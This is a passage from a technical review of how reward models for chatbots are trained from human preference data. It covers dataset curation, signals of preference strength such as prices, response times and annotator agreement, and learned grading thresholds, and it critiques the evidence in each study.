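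Using over 300 times as much data came with a gain of only three points on RewardBench, but a far larger one on the newer tests. The 15-point gain on Arena votes is notable because *WorldPM* had found no benefit from more data on votes from the same site. So more data can help a reward model predict people's tastes, but this seems to require comparisons of a different kind from forum votes. Some of the gain may also come from public sources that resemble the tests.

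### Separating quantity from curation

To find out how much of this came from size, Liu and colleagues ran experiments on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million pairs without curation didn't produce a better model than the small starting set. With curation, scores kept rising as the dataset grew, rising most in the second stage, which added the most pairs. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and putting them back raised the scores further. In the final version, a model trained with these recycled pairs averaged 88.6 on the seven tests.

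Extra data therefore helped only when it was curated, and the gains then grew with the amount of data. Much of the improvement still came from the first part of the data. After training on only 1.8% of the training set, or about 290,000 pairs, the model beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The team also tested each kind of checking in the first round, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0. When language models filtered the new pairs without human examples, the score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering added 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without examples.

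Another experiment varied how carefully people compared answers. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had the AI-written notes, and 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. Each group judged different pairs, but reward models trained on those pairs beforehand had differed by at most 0.6 points. Spending more time on each comparison can therefore help more than collecting more comparisons, at least when annotators would otherwise judge on first impressions.

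These tests cover only one round, because repeating the whole process for each variant would have taken too many resources. The later filtering keeps labels on which several models agree, so it could mistake a sincere minority preference for an error, and this can't be detected from the scores. Liu and colleagues accept that some of the discarded pairs may have been correct, and they did not have people check the reversed pairs.

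### Three thousand examples for a judge with rubrics

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, and can need very little preference data. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write a short rubric for each pair of answers and another to judge the answers by it. A rubric might require that a summary not break off mid-sentence. A much larger language model supplied the training examples by analysing why one answer was preferred, and the team kept only rubrics that led to the right choice.

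Average accuracy on three public tests was 85.6% with 1,000 examples for the rubric writer and 86.0% with 12,000. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, but further increases, up to 20,000, made no clear difference.

Before it was trained as a judge, the underlying 8-billion-parameter language model scored 76.4% when asked to choose directly and 85.8% when given the rubrics. Training it on 3,000 examples raised that to 87.0%. The examples mostly taught the model to apply knowledge from its earlier training, whereas a conventional reward model must learn from comparisons how to turn such knowledge into a score. The plateau at 3,000 examples therefore doesn't show how many comparisons a conventional reward model needs. It does suggest that a developer who can afford to run a judge that writes its reasons may not need to collect human preferences on the scale of Llama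 2.

### Another pair of the same kind, or a different one

The arguments for small datasets and for large ones conflict less than they seem to, because they usually concern different kinds of added data. If accuracy rises by one point with each doubling, as in the likelier reading of Bai and colleagues' formula, then 10,000 more pairs of the same kind add about 0.17 points to a dataset of 80,000 pairs and about 0.014 points to a dataset of a million. Ten thousand pairs that cover a weakness can help far more, as SafeRLHF did for safety and OffsetBias probably did for subtle errors.

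A change of subject isn't enough to make a pair different in this sense. In *WorldPM*, a model trained only on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange did about as well on general tests as one trained on the whole site. Giving more weight to unusual programming topics also made little difference. Changing the community mattered much more. With 800,000 training pairs from each site, the RewardBench score was 84.4 for Stack Exchange, 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. How people judge, and what is wrong with the losing answer, seem to matter more than what the question is about.

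The main disagreement is over pairs on which the current reward model is unsure. Lin and colleagues discard them as noise. Skywork's 2025 process searches for them and pays people to judge some of them, before its second stage relies on labels that models already agree about. Both approaches can work, because an uncertain pair may contain a careless label or a distinction the model hasn't learned yet. The reward gap alone doesn't show which it is. A second careful judgement can show this, but it costs as much as a new comparison.

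Shen and colleagues suggest that publishers of preference datasets report how much the full set improves on a random 10% to 25% of it. A small improvement would indicate that buying more of the same data is poor value, but not what to buy instead. To find that out, a developer could add equally large batches from several sources to the same starting set and compare the results on more than one test.

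## Measuring preference strength by price, response time and agreement (2025)

A larger or better preference dataset can still record only which answer annotators preferred. In 2025, researchers argued that this record lacks information that no number of extra comparisons can supply. They tried to collect that information by asking annotators to put a price on the better answer, timing their choices, and measuring how much several annotators agreed.

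### One win each

Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of a chatbot that answer only two prompts differently.

| Prompt | Version A | Version B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | Three or four days | About three weeks | A |
| Write a birthday message for my neighbour. | Friendly but a little stiff | Friendly and more graceful | B |

Each version wins once, but most people would choose version A because a stiff birthday message does no harm. If version B also wrote a better thank-you note, it would win two comparisons to one but still be the worse choice. Whitfill and Slocum use a similar example with three prompts, in which fixing a medical error is worth 100 and each of two style improvements is worth 0.2.

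They prove that no training method that uses only the winners can always find the model its developer prefers. For example, two developers might agree on the winner for both prompts, but one runs a cookery site and prefers version A, while the other sells greeting cards and prefers version B. Their comparisons are identical, so any such method will give them both the same version, which will be the wrong one for one of them. More comparisons won't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

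The theorem assumes that a developer can rank any two models, and that the rankings satisfy the usual axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C). Under these axioms, a model's value is a sum of the values of its answers to each prompt. The theorem also assumes that each record shows the developer's true preference, with no random variation.

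The result matters only if the developer faces a trade-off. If a third version gave the safe advice and wrote the graceful message, the developer could identify it as the best from the winners alone. To show that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons while training a chatbot with DPO, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those losses may have risen because the chatbot generalised badly rather than because of a trade-off. The theorem also doesn't show how often training on winners picks the wrong model, or how much worse that model is.

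Grades would resolve this example, since the rice pair would be labelled "significantly better" and the birthday pair "slightly better". But they wouldn't show whether one "significantly better" label outweighs four "slightly better" labels, so the same argument applies to grades in a weaker form.

### Can inconsistent choices reveal strength?

The Bradley–Terry model appears to offer a way around the theorem, because it estimates preference strength from how often people disagree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that if one person judged every pair many times and followed this model, their choices would reveal how much they value each answer, apart from the zero point. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the records it considers contain no randomness.

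Real data rarely meets these conditions, because most datasets have one judgement per pair. Pooling different people's choices also causes a problem. Suppose 70 people in 100 favour answer A by 1.0 and the other 30 favour answer B by 3.0. If each of them chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, A wins 53% of the time and the best-fitting gap is 0.1 in A's favour, even though their true gaps average 0.2 in B's favour.

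Gölz and colleagues calculate how large the loss can be in the worst case when each person provides a single comparison. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. Then, for any training method, there is some population in which the best answer is worth, on average, at least 2.5 times as much as what the method picks. Typical populations may lose much less.

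Reward models learn something about preference strength from choices alone. In simulations with known true values, *ResponseRank* reports a correlation of about 0.5 between the sizes of the true gaps and those predicted by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A correlation of 0 would mean the model had learned nothing about size, and 1 would be perfect.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and Upwork freelancers, judge over 25,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For each pair, the annotators entered their willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, but they never actually paid. They earned about $15 an hour and reported that naming an amount made each comparison take roughly 6% to 10% longer.

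The extreme values look sensible. In one pair with a value of 6.34, the question was about data structures and the rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately.

To train on an amount w, the team replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error:

loss = (gap − w)²

Suppose the rice pair has a w of 3, the misspelling pair has a w of 0.1, and both have a gap of 1.0. The rice pair's pull is 4.0 towards a wider gap, and the misspelling pair's is 1.8 towards a narrower one. When annotators disagree, the best-fitting gap is the average of their amounts. In the example with 100 people, this is correctly 0.2 in B's favour. But averages are sensitive to extreme values. If someone types 30 instead of 3, the pull on the rice pair rises from 4 to 58.

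### Is a dollar worth the same to everyone?

Whitfill and Slocum prefer to measure preference strength in dollars rather than on a rating scale because $5 is always five times $1. This works for comparing one person's offers, but a wealthy annotator may offer $10 for an improvement that matters less to them than a $1 improvement matters to a student.

The team divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This corrects for annotators who write larger numbers throughout, and for those who exaggerate because the money is imaginary, provided they exaggerate everything by the same factor. However, it also erases real differences between annotators. An annotator who happened to receive mostly near-ties would have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it would inflate trivial preferences.

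The paper justifies the division with a proof that multiplying all of a developer's values by one constant leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The proof doesn't cover multiplying different people's values by different constants and then pooling them. The constants would be easier to set if several annotators had priced the same pairs, but each pair in the training data has only one annotator. On a small separate set, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time, presumably on the choice of answer and not the amount.

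### What the prices improved

In the most direct test, annotators compared pairs of models that differed on three prompts. They chose and priced the answers to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO, a statistically significant difference. But the team had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Annotators may also have added up their prices to decide which model they preferred overall.

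The team then used the full dataset to tune a 7-billion-parameter chatbot from Mistral. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out pairs, using the tuned chatbot's own probabilities as reward scores.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0 | 49.0 |
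| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |

Training on prices shifted the chatbot's focus from style to substance, as the theory predicts. Yet both versions did little better than guessing overall, and the results depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, accuracy on all pairs was 50% for the version trained on choices and 65% for the one trained on prices. With a stronger penalty, it was 34% for both, far worse than guessing.

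On Arena Hard, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. The paper describes this as almost 55% more wins, but on 500 requests that is about 30 wins instead of 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

The largest gain came from a simulation that used an existing reward model's scores as the true values. Training on the exact differences between scores gave a 50% higher average reward than training only on which response scored higher. Human prices are far noisier than these scores, so the 50% figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast of the gain from human data.

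### Timing the choice

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model from psychology, to measure preference strength from response time. The model assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about both options and chooses once the evidence for one reaches a fixed level. The evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in value.

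If the times are ignored, the model gives the same predictions as Bradley–Terry. With the times included, it predicts the following averages, where a tie takes 1 unit of time.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Response time is most useful for measuring strong preferences. As the gap grows from 3 to 6, the chance of choosing the better answer hardly changes, but the average response time nearly halves.

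*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that response times can also correct for pooling people with different preferences. In the example with 100 people, the 30 who strongly prefer B would tend to choose quickly, and the method gives quick choices more weight. It recovers the true average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice, as long as everyone requires the same amount of evidence before choosing. If some people required more, a cautious annotator who chose slowly would look like one with weak preferences.

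Both teams had good results, but on tasks other than comparing chatbot answers. Sawarni and colleagues used simulated data and an image task, while Echenique and colleagues used simulations and an experiment about choosing between payments at different times. Reading two long answers takes far longer than glancing at two pictures, and Sawarni and colleagues note that this extra time may depend on the text. Response time also reflects how easy a choice is, so people can reject an obvious misspelling as quickly as dangerous advice.

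### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* introduces a method of the same name, developed by Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, that needs only a rough sign of strength. It works as follows:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which the signal means roughly the same thing. For response times, a group might contain one annotator's judgements of answers of similar length.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, for example from the fastest choice to the slowest.
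3. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model so that its gaps follow the ranking.

The loss treats the ranking as a series of draws. The chance that a comparison comes first is e^gap divided by the sum of e^gap over everything in the group. That comparison is then removed, and the calculation repeats for the next place. If the rice pair ranks above the misspelling pair and both have a gap of 1.0, the chance of the correct order is 0.42 × 0.73, or 0.31. Training widens the rice pair's gap with a pull of 0.58 and narrows the misspelling pair's gap with a pull of 0.15. Once the rice pair's gap reaches 3.0, training widens both gaps.

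With the imaginary comparison included, every real gap has to be above 0, so the reward model learns which answer won. For a group with only one real comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can mix data with and without a strength signal. Unlike methods that use a margin or a weight, this one assigns no number to "significantly better".

### Three signals on MultiPref

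The team tested the method on MultiPref, where four annotators graded each pair. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on about 7,800 pairs, using one randomly selected annotator's choice for each pair and leaving out ties. The scores are percentages averaged over 30 runs.

| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | 78.4 |
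| Random order | 47.7 | 76.3 |
| Response time | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| The annotator's own grade | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 | 80.0 |

Agreement added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2. The annotator's own grade added 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Response time did no better than a random order, and both scored about five points below the model with no signal.

The team attributes the failure of response time partly to how MultiPref recorded it. The recorded time also included grading the preference, judging qualities such as truthfulness and writing justifications. Response time depended much more on the length of the answers than on preference strength. For a typical annotator, its correlation was 0.47 with length and −0.08 with agreement.

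The team gives two reasons for the grades' result. First, MultiPref has only two grades, "slightly" and "significantly" better, so most rankings contained just two comparisons. Because slight preferences were more common, a third of the comparisons had no partner and fell back to the Bradley–Terry loss. Second, people's reports of their own preference strength are noisy. The grades still carried information, since they scored 5.5 points higher than a random order. Some of that difference may come from the comparisons without partners, which a bad ranking couldn't harm.

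The agreement signal is itself built from grades. Each clear preference counts as 1 and each slight one as 0.5, votes for the other answer are subtracted, and the total is divided by four. The experiment therefore compares one person's grade with the average of four people's grades.

How the agreement scores were used in training also mattered. Using them as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Shuffling half of the agreement scores among the pairs spoiled the ranking enough to push the result below the Bradley–Terry model. The team didn't tune a chatbot against any of these reward models.

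### A grade or a second opinion?

Getting a second opinion costs more than asking for a grade or a price, because another person has to read both answers. For Skywork's second project, Liu and colleagues put the cost of a human comparison at $0.10 to $0.70. At that rate, asking for a price would add at most about seven cents per pair, while a second opinion would double the cost.

A second opinion can expose a careless click, but even a hundred opinions may not show whether the rejected answer gave dangerous advice or only misspelled a word. Agreement scores can also hide strong preferences, as in the MultiPref pairs where Zhang and colleagues found significant preferences on both sides. If two annotators clearly prefer one answer and two clearly prefer the other, the agreement score is 0, the same as if all four had called it a tie.

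A fair test would hold the number of judgements constant. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) does this for ordinary labelling tasks, using 12,000 annotations to label either 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. *ResponseRank* didn't run such a test, but it includes results for smaller training sets, which allow a rough comparison. Getting four opinions on a quarter of the pairs takes as many judgements as getting one opinion on all of them, and the results for a quarter should lie between those for 20% and 30%.

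| Use of about 7,800 judgements | Accuracy on MultiPref | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One choice per pair, three passes through the data | 70.9 | 52.6 |
| One choice per pair, two passes | 74.2 | 51.1 |
| One graded choice per pair | 73.9 | 53.2 |
| Four graded opinions on 20% to 30% of the pairs | 74.5 to 75.0 | 37.7 to 41.2 |

Reward models trained on fewer pairs with four opinions each did at least as well on MultiPref's own held-out pairs as models trained on more pairs with one opinion each. On RewardBench 2, they scored more than 10 points lower. The extra opinions seem to have helped the models learn these annotators' shared tastes, while doing well on unfamiliar prompts seems to have required a wider range of training pairs. The models trained on fewer pairs also had fewer training steps, which may explain part of the difference.

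Based on these figures, collecting one graded judgement per pair first seems better, at least for a dataset of this size. A developer could then pay for second opinions on the pairs marked "significantly better", where a wrong label does the most harm if training uses a margin or weight based on preference strength.

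## Reward models that learn the grading scale from the data (2026)

The margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels all depend on numbers chosen by hand, such as a margin of 3 for the top grade. In March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues proposed learning these numbers from the comparisons. Their method adapts ordered logit, a statistical model for answers in ordered categories, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" in a survey.

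### Cutting the reward gap into grades

Ordered logit assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap between two answers with random error. The grade depends on where the perceived gap falls relative to a set of thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are ±0.3, ±1.5 and ±3.0. An annotator who perceives a gap above 3.0 marks the first answer "much better", between 1.5 and 3.0 "better", and between 0.3 and 1.5 "slightly better". A perceived gap between −0.3 and 0.3 is a tie, and below −0.3 the same grades apply to the second answer.

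The errors follow the same logistic distribution as in the Bradley–Terry model. With σ for the logistic function, the chances of the top two grades are:

P(much better) = σ(gap − 3.0)

P(better) = σ(gap − 1.5) − σ(gap − 3.0)

| Grade | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1.0 | Gap of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 5% | 12% | 50% |
| Better | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| Slightly better | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| Tie | 15% | 12% | 3% |
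| Any grade for the other answer | 43% | 21% | 4% |

The loss is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's grade. If the rice pair has a gap of 1.0 and the annotator marked the sound advice "much better", that probability is 12%, so the loss is 2.13 and the pull is 0.88. Llama 2's large margin gave the same figures. For the top grade, ordered logit is the same as the margin loss, except that the model learns the margin during training.

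The middle grades work differently because they also have an upper limit. The next table shows the pull at several gaps. A negative pull narrows the gap.

| Reward gap | Much better | Better | Slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.32 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.12 | −0.85 | −0.96 |

The misspelling pair, marked "slightly better", settles at a gap of 0.9, halfway between its two thresholds. With a margin, its gap would keep growing. Soft labels also stop the gap from growing, but the developer sets the stopping point in advance, whereas here it moves with the thresholds during training. If annotators rarely click "much better" even when the gap is wide, training moves the outer threshold further out.

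However, the method uses the same thresholds for all annotators. If one vendor's annotators grade more firmly than another's, as may have happened with HelpSteer3, the thresholds have to be a compromise between the two groups. The method also treats each label as one person's grade, but the published HelpSteer grades are averages, and an average of 0 reflects disagreement rather than a tie.

### Keeping the thresholds finite

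Without some restriction, training can lower the loss just by scaling up all the scores and thresholds. For example, a pair marked "better" might have a score gap of 2.25, halfway between the thresholds at 1.5 and 3.0. The model gives that grade a 36% chance. Doubling every score and threshold raises the chance to 64%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99.9%, even though the gap is still halfway between the thresholds.

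Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair's score gap lies between the right thresholds, the loss can always go lower, so no finite solution is best. When they trained on HelpSteer3 without a restriction, the scores and thresholds kept growing. They therefore add a penalty to the loss, equal to a weight λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The penalty also keeps the scores in bounds, because wide score gaps don't fit between closely spaced thresholds.

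The best value of λ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset. The method therefore replaces several hand-picked margins with one hand-tuned number, which partly determines the size of the learned thresholds. With λ at 0.1, the thresholds sometimes stayed constant for long periods and then jumped. The team didn't evaluate model versions saved during a jump because their scores were unstable.

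### Two variants

HelpSteer has seven grades, counting ties, so a model needs six thresholds to separate them. A symmetric version learns three and mirrors them, so "much better" requires the same reward gap whichever answer wins. The paper proves that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two answers would only reverse the direction of the grade. An asymmetric version learns all six, which lets it fit biases such as the slight preference for the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference.

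The all-threshold loss treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question, whether the gap is on the correct side, and adds up six ordinary logistic losses instead of modeling a probability for each grade. It therefore penalizes large errors much more than ordered logit does. If the rice pair has a gap of −4, which is on the wrong side of all six thresholds, the pull is 5.6, compared with 1.0 under ordered logit.

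The paper's formula for this loss seems to contain an error. As written, it gives "slightly better" the same target range as a tie and puts an upper limit on "much better". The ordered logit formula has the right boundaries, so the error may be only in the notation. If the code has the same error, that could help explain why this variant did worse.

### Wins and losses on two benchmarks

The team trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Zephyr (7 billion). The table gives RewardBench scores, with the best in each row in bold.

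| Data and starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Symmetric ordered logit | Asymmetric ordered logit | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** | 76.5 | 76.4 |
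| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** | 68.5 | 67.4 |

The symmetric version scored highest in three of the six rows and averaged 78.5, compared with 76.8 for the scaled loss and 75.4 for the margin. The results were closer on RM-Bench, where the symmetric version scored highest in four of six rows and averaged 63.8, compared with 62.8 for the margin and 62.0 for the scaled loss.

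These leads are small compared with how much the scores seem to vary by chance, and the team ran each setting only once, with the same random seed. Both 7-billion-parameter models are tuned versions of Mistral 7B, yet soft labels on HelpSteer2 scored 69.4 with one and 80.7 with the other. The symmetric version beat the asymmetric one in 10 of 12 tests, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. But the asymmetric version's three extra numbers should hardly affect its score when it learns from thousands of comparisons, so a difference as large as 7.9 points probably has another cause.

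The tables also leave out the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so they can show which way of using grades worked best, but not how much grades helped compared with not using them.

### Smaller errors, or a smaller scale?

Afsharrad and colleagues compare symmetric ordered logit with the ordinary loss in a separate analysis of errors on RewardBench, using Llama and HelpSteer2. The model trained with the ordinary loss scored the wrong answer higher in 433 pairs, and the ordered logit model did so in 282, or 35% fewer. The wrong answer's average lead fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. They present this as a large improvement in the severity of the errors.

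The 87% figure is based on raw reward units, and the two models may use different scales. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordered logit model's scores close together, while the ordinary model has no similar constraint. If the ordinary model's score gaps are also about eight times as large on pairs it ranks correctly, its errors are proportionally no worse. Dividing all its scores by eight would then remove the difference without changing any rankings.

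The ordinary model seems overconfident. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a wrong lead of 3.83 means 98% confidence in the worse answer, whereas 0.50 means 62%. This could matter in reinforcement learning if the developer uses the raw scores, but less if they are rescaled first, as Meta did for Llama 2. A fairer test would have compared each model's wrong leads with its own typical lead.

### Predicting the grade itself

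Learned thresholds also let a reward model predict which grade an annotator would give. The paper's introduction reports about 85% accuracy within one grade on held-out data, a figure that comes from the HelpSteer3 validation set. The model predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time on that set. On the 448 pairs of the HelpSteer2 test set, accuracy was 72.5% within one grade and 29.7% for the exact grade.

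Predicting within one grade is fairly easy on a seven-point scale. Given the mix of grades in HelpSteer2-Preference, a model that predicted a tie for every pair would be within one grade about 55% of the time and exactly right about 22% of the time. The learned thresholds beat this baseline, but by less than you might expect from the headline figure.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether a developer could train an ordinary reward model first and add the thresholds afterwards. They used models trained with the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels. On the test set, these models' predictions were within one grade of the label for only 37% to 49% of pairs, which is worse than always predicting a tie.

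The comparison was probably unfair to the models with added thresholds. The team fitted those thresholds to score gaps on the training pairs, which the models had already learned and so separated more widely than new pairs. The margin model was within one grade on 77.8% of training pairs but only 48.7% of test pairs. Fitting the thresholds to held-out pairs might have removed much of the difference between these models and the ordered logit model. The ordered logit model also fell sharply, from 95.7% to 72.5%, so it had partly memorised its training data.

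### Adding noise to the grades

To see how annotators' mistakes affect training, the team changed some of the HelpSteer2 labels and retrained the symmetric version from Llama. In one test they moved labels one grade up or down, and in the other they replaced labels with random ones. The table gives the RewardBench scores.

| Share of labels changed | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
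| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving a label by one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. The scores stayed high even when the team moved every label, which suggests that the exact grade matters little on RewardBench as long as the direction is right. Replacing a label with a random grade can reverse a preference, because three of the seven grades favour the other answer. Replacing half the labels, which reverses about a fifth of the preferences, lowered the score by 8.6 points.

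The one-grade changes largely cancel out because each label had an equal chance of moving up or down. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless call the changes systematic and suggest that the thresholds absorb them. Consistent overstatement by one annotator, or by all of a vendor's annotators, would be a different problem. The team also tested only one loss this way, so the results don't show that learned thresholds tolerate noise better than a margin does.

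The first column gives another sign of how much chance affects the results. The score rose by 3.8 points when the share of changed labels went from 75% to 100%, which is almost as large as the 4.1-point lead over the margin loss with the same model and data.

### A rating scale for each answer

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) applies the grading scale to each answer instead of to the difference between two answers. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model prompts a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 9 and takes the probability of each digit coming next. These probabilities form a distribution over ratings, and its mean is the answer's score.

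Suppose the sound rice advice gets an 8 or a 6 with equal probability, and the dangerous advice gets a 2 with 80% probability and a 7 with 20%. The average ratings are 7.0 and 3.0. The sound advice has the higher rating whenever it gets an 8, and 80% of the time when it gets a 6. The predicted chance that the sound advice is preferred is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%, and the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

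A wide or two-peaked distribution could show that people would disagree about an answer, which a single score can't do. The paper's main experiments don't check whether the peaks match real disagreements.

This training needs only the winner of each pair, so it doesn't measure preference strength. If the model put all its probability on ratings of 8 and 2 for the rice answers, and 9 and 8 for the misspelling answers, the loss would be zero for both pairs. A second method, region flooding tuning, adds a label of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each answer and steers the ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. The ratings of a good and a bad answer should then end up further apart than those of two good answers. Like the safety labels for Llama 2, these labels also give each score a meaning that doesn't depend on comparison with another answer, so a developer could reject every answer rated below 4.

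The team trained models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 public pairs. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, 2.9 points above GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. But those models also differ in size and training data, so a better estimate of what the rating distribution adds comes from changing only the loss. Replacing it with the Bradley–Terry loss in the 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

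At all four model sizes, the quality labels raised scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of questions with checkable answers but lowered RewardBench scores by 0.2 to 2.4 points. GPT-4o supplied most of these labels, and people corrected them mainly where an answer was verifiably wrong.

Labels from human experts worked better. Six experts graded the answers in about 31,000 role-play examples, and the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on these plus an equal amount of general data. Average accuracy on a role-play test was 66.3% with the ordinary loss and 70.2% with region flooding tuning. The paper also tested a loss it calls a margin, though it is a scaled loss that weights each pair by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two quality labels are. This simpler way of using the same labels reached 67.9%, 2.3 points below region flooding tuning.

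### Adjusting the margin for noisy prompts

Annotators may be less reliable on some prompts than on others, for instance when the request is vague. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, September 2026) adapts DPO to allow for this. DPO has no reward model, so the reward gap is based on how much more training has raised the likelihood of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The method subtracts a margin of 1, 2 or 3 from this gap, depending on the grade, and adjusts for a noise level q, which is learned for each prompt and can range from 0.5 to 2.

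They tried two formulas, and the result of each goes into the usual logistic loss:

gap / q − margin

(gap − margin) / q

Suppose the rice pair has a margin of 3 and a noise level q of 2. Under the upper formula, the result turns positive only once the gap passes 6, so a noisy prompt needs a wider gap. Under the lower formula, the gap still only has to pass 3, but training pushes towards it less strongly. At a gap of 1.0, the push is 0.37, compared with 0.88 when q is 1.

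Only the noise level is learned here, and the margins are still chosen by hand. Unlike the thresholds in ordered logit, these margins set no upper limit for the middle grades.

One comparison isn't enough to tell how noisy a prompt is, because a small gap between answers and a noisy prompt look the same. Several comparisons of answers to the same prompt can help if their margins don't add up. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, each with a margin of 1. If A is also only slightly better than C, no fixed set of scores fits all three margins, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that in their model this mismatch determines the noise level. If A is instead "better" than C, with a margin of 2, the margins add up and the noise level stays unknown. Only 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 training prompts had such a mismatch, and none of HelpSteer2's did.

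The team therefore estimated noise by pooling prompts. They divided the prompts into five groups and trained five extra chatbots, each on four of the groups. They then measured how far the gaps on the remaining group were above or below their margins, and trained a small network to predict q from a prompt's text. The team acknowledges that the estimate may reflect hard prompts or the extra chatbots' own errors as well as unreliable annotators.

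The paper also tests whether strong grades are more reliable. When two of the three annotators for a HelpSteer3 pair agreed on the winner and their average grade was 1.5 or lower, the third agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When the average was higher, the third always agreed. But NVIDIA's data cleaning guaranteed this perfect agreement, because it had already removed every pair whose three grades spanned more than 2 points. If two annotators favour one answer with an average grade above 1.5, a vote for the other answer makes the span at least 3.

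The best version of the method also divides each answer's contribution to the gap by its length, since long answers otherwise produce larger totals. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3. The middle column gives the win rate against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, judged by Skywork's 2025 reward model. The last column gives the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, judged by GPT-4.1 and adjusted for length. SimPO is an existing method that also divides by length but ignores grades.

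| Method | Against DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 16.4 |
| SimPO | 58.9 | 15.3 |
| Margin | 54.8 | 15.7 |
| Margin and noise level | 55.8 | 17.0 |
| Margin and length adjustment | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| Margin, length adjustment and noise level | 65.3 | 21.6 |

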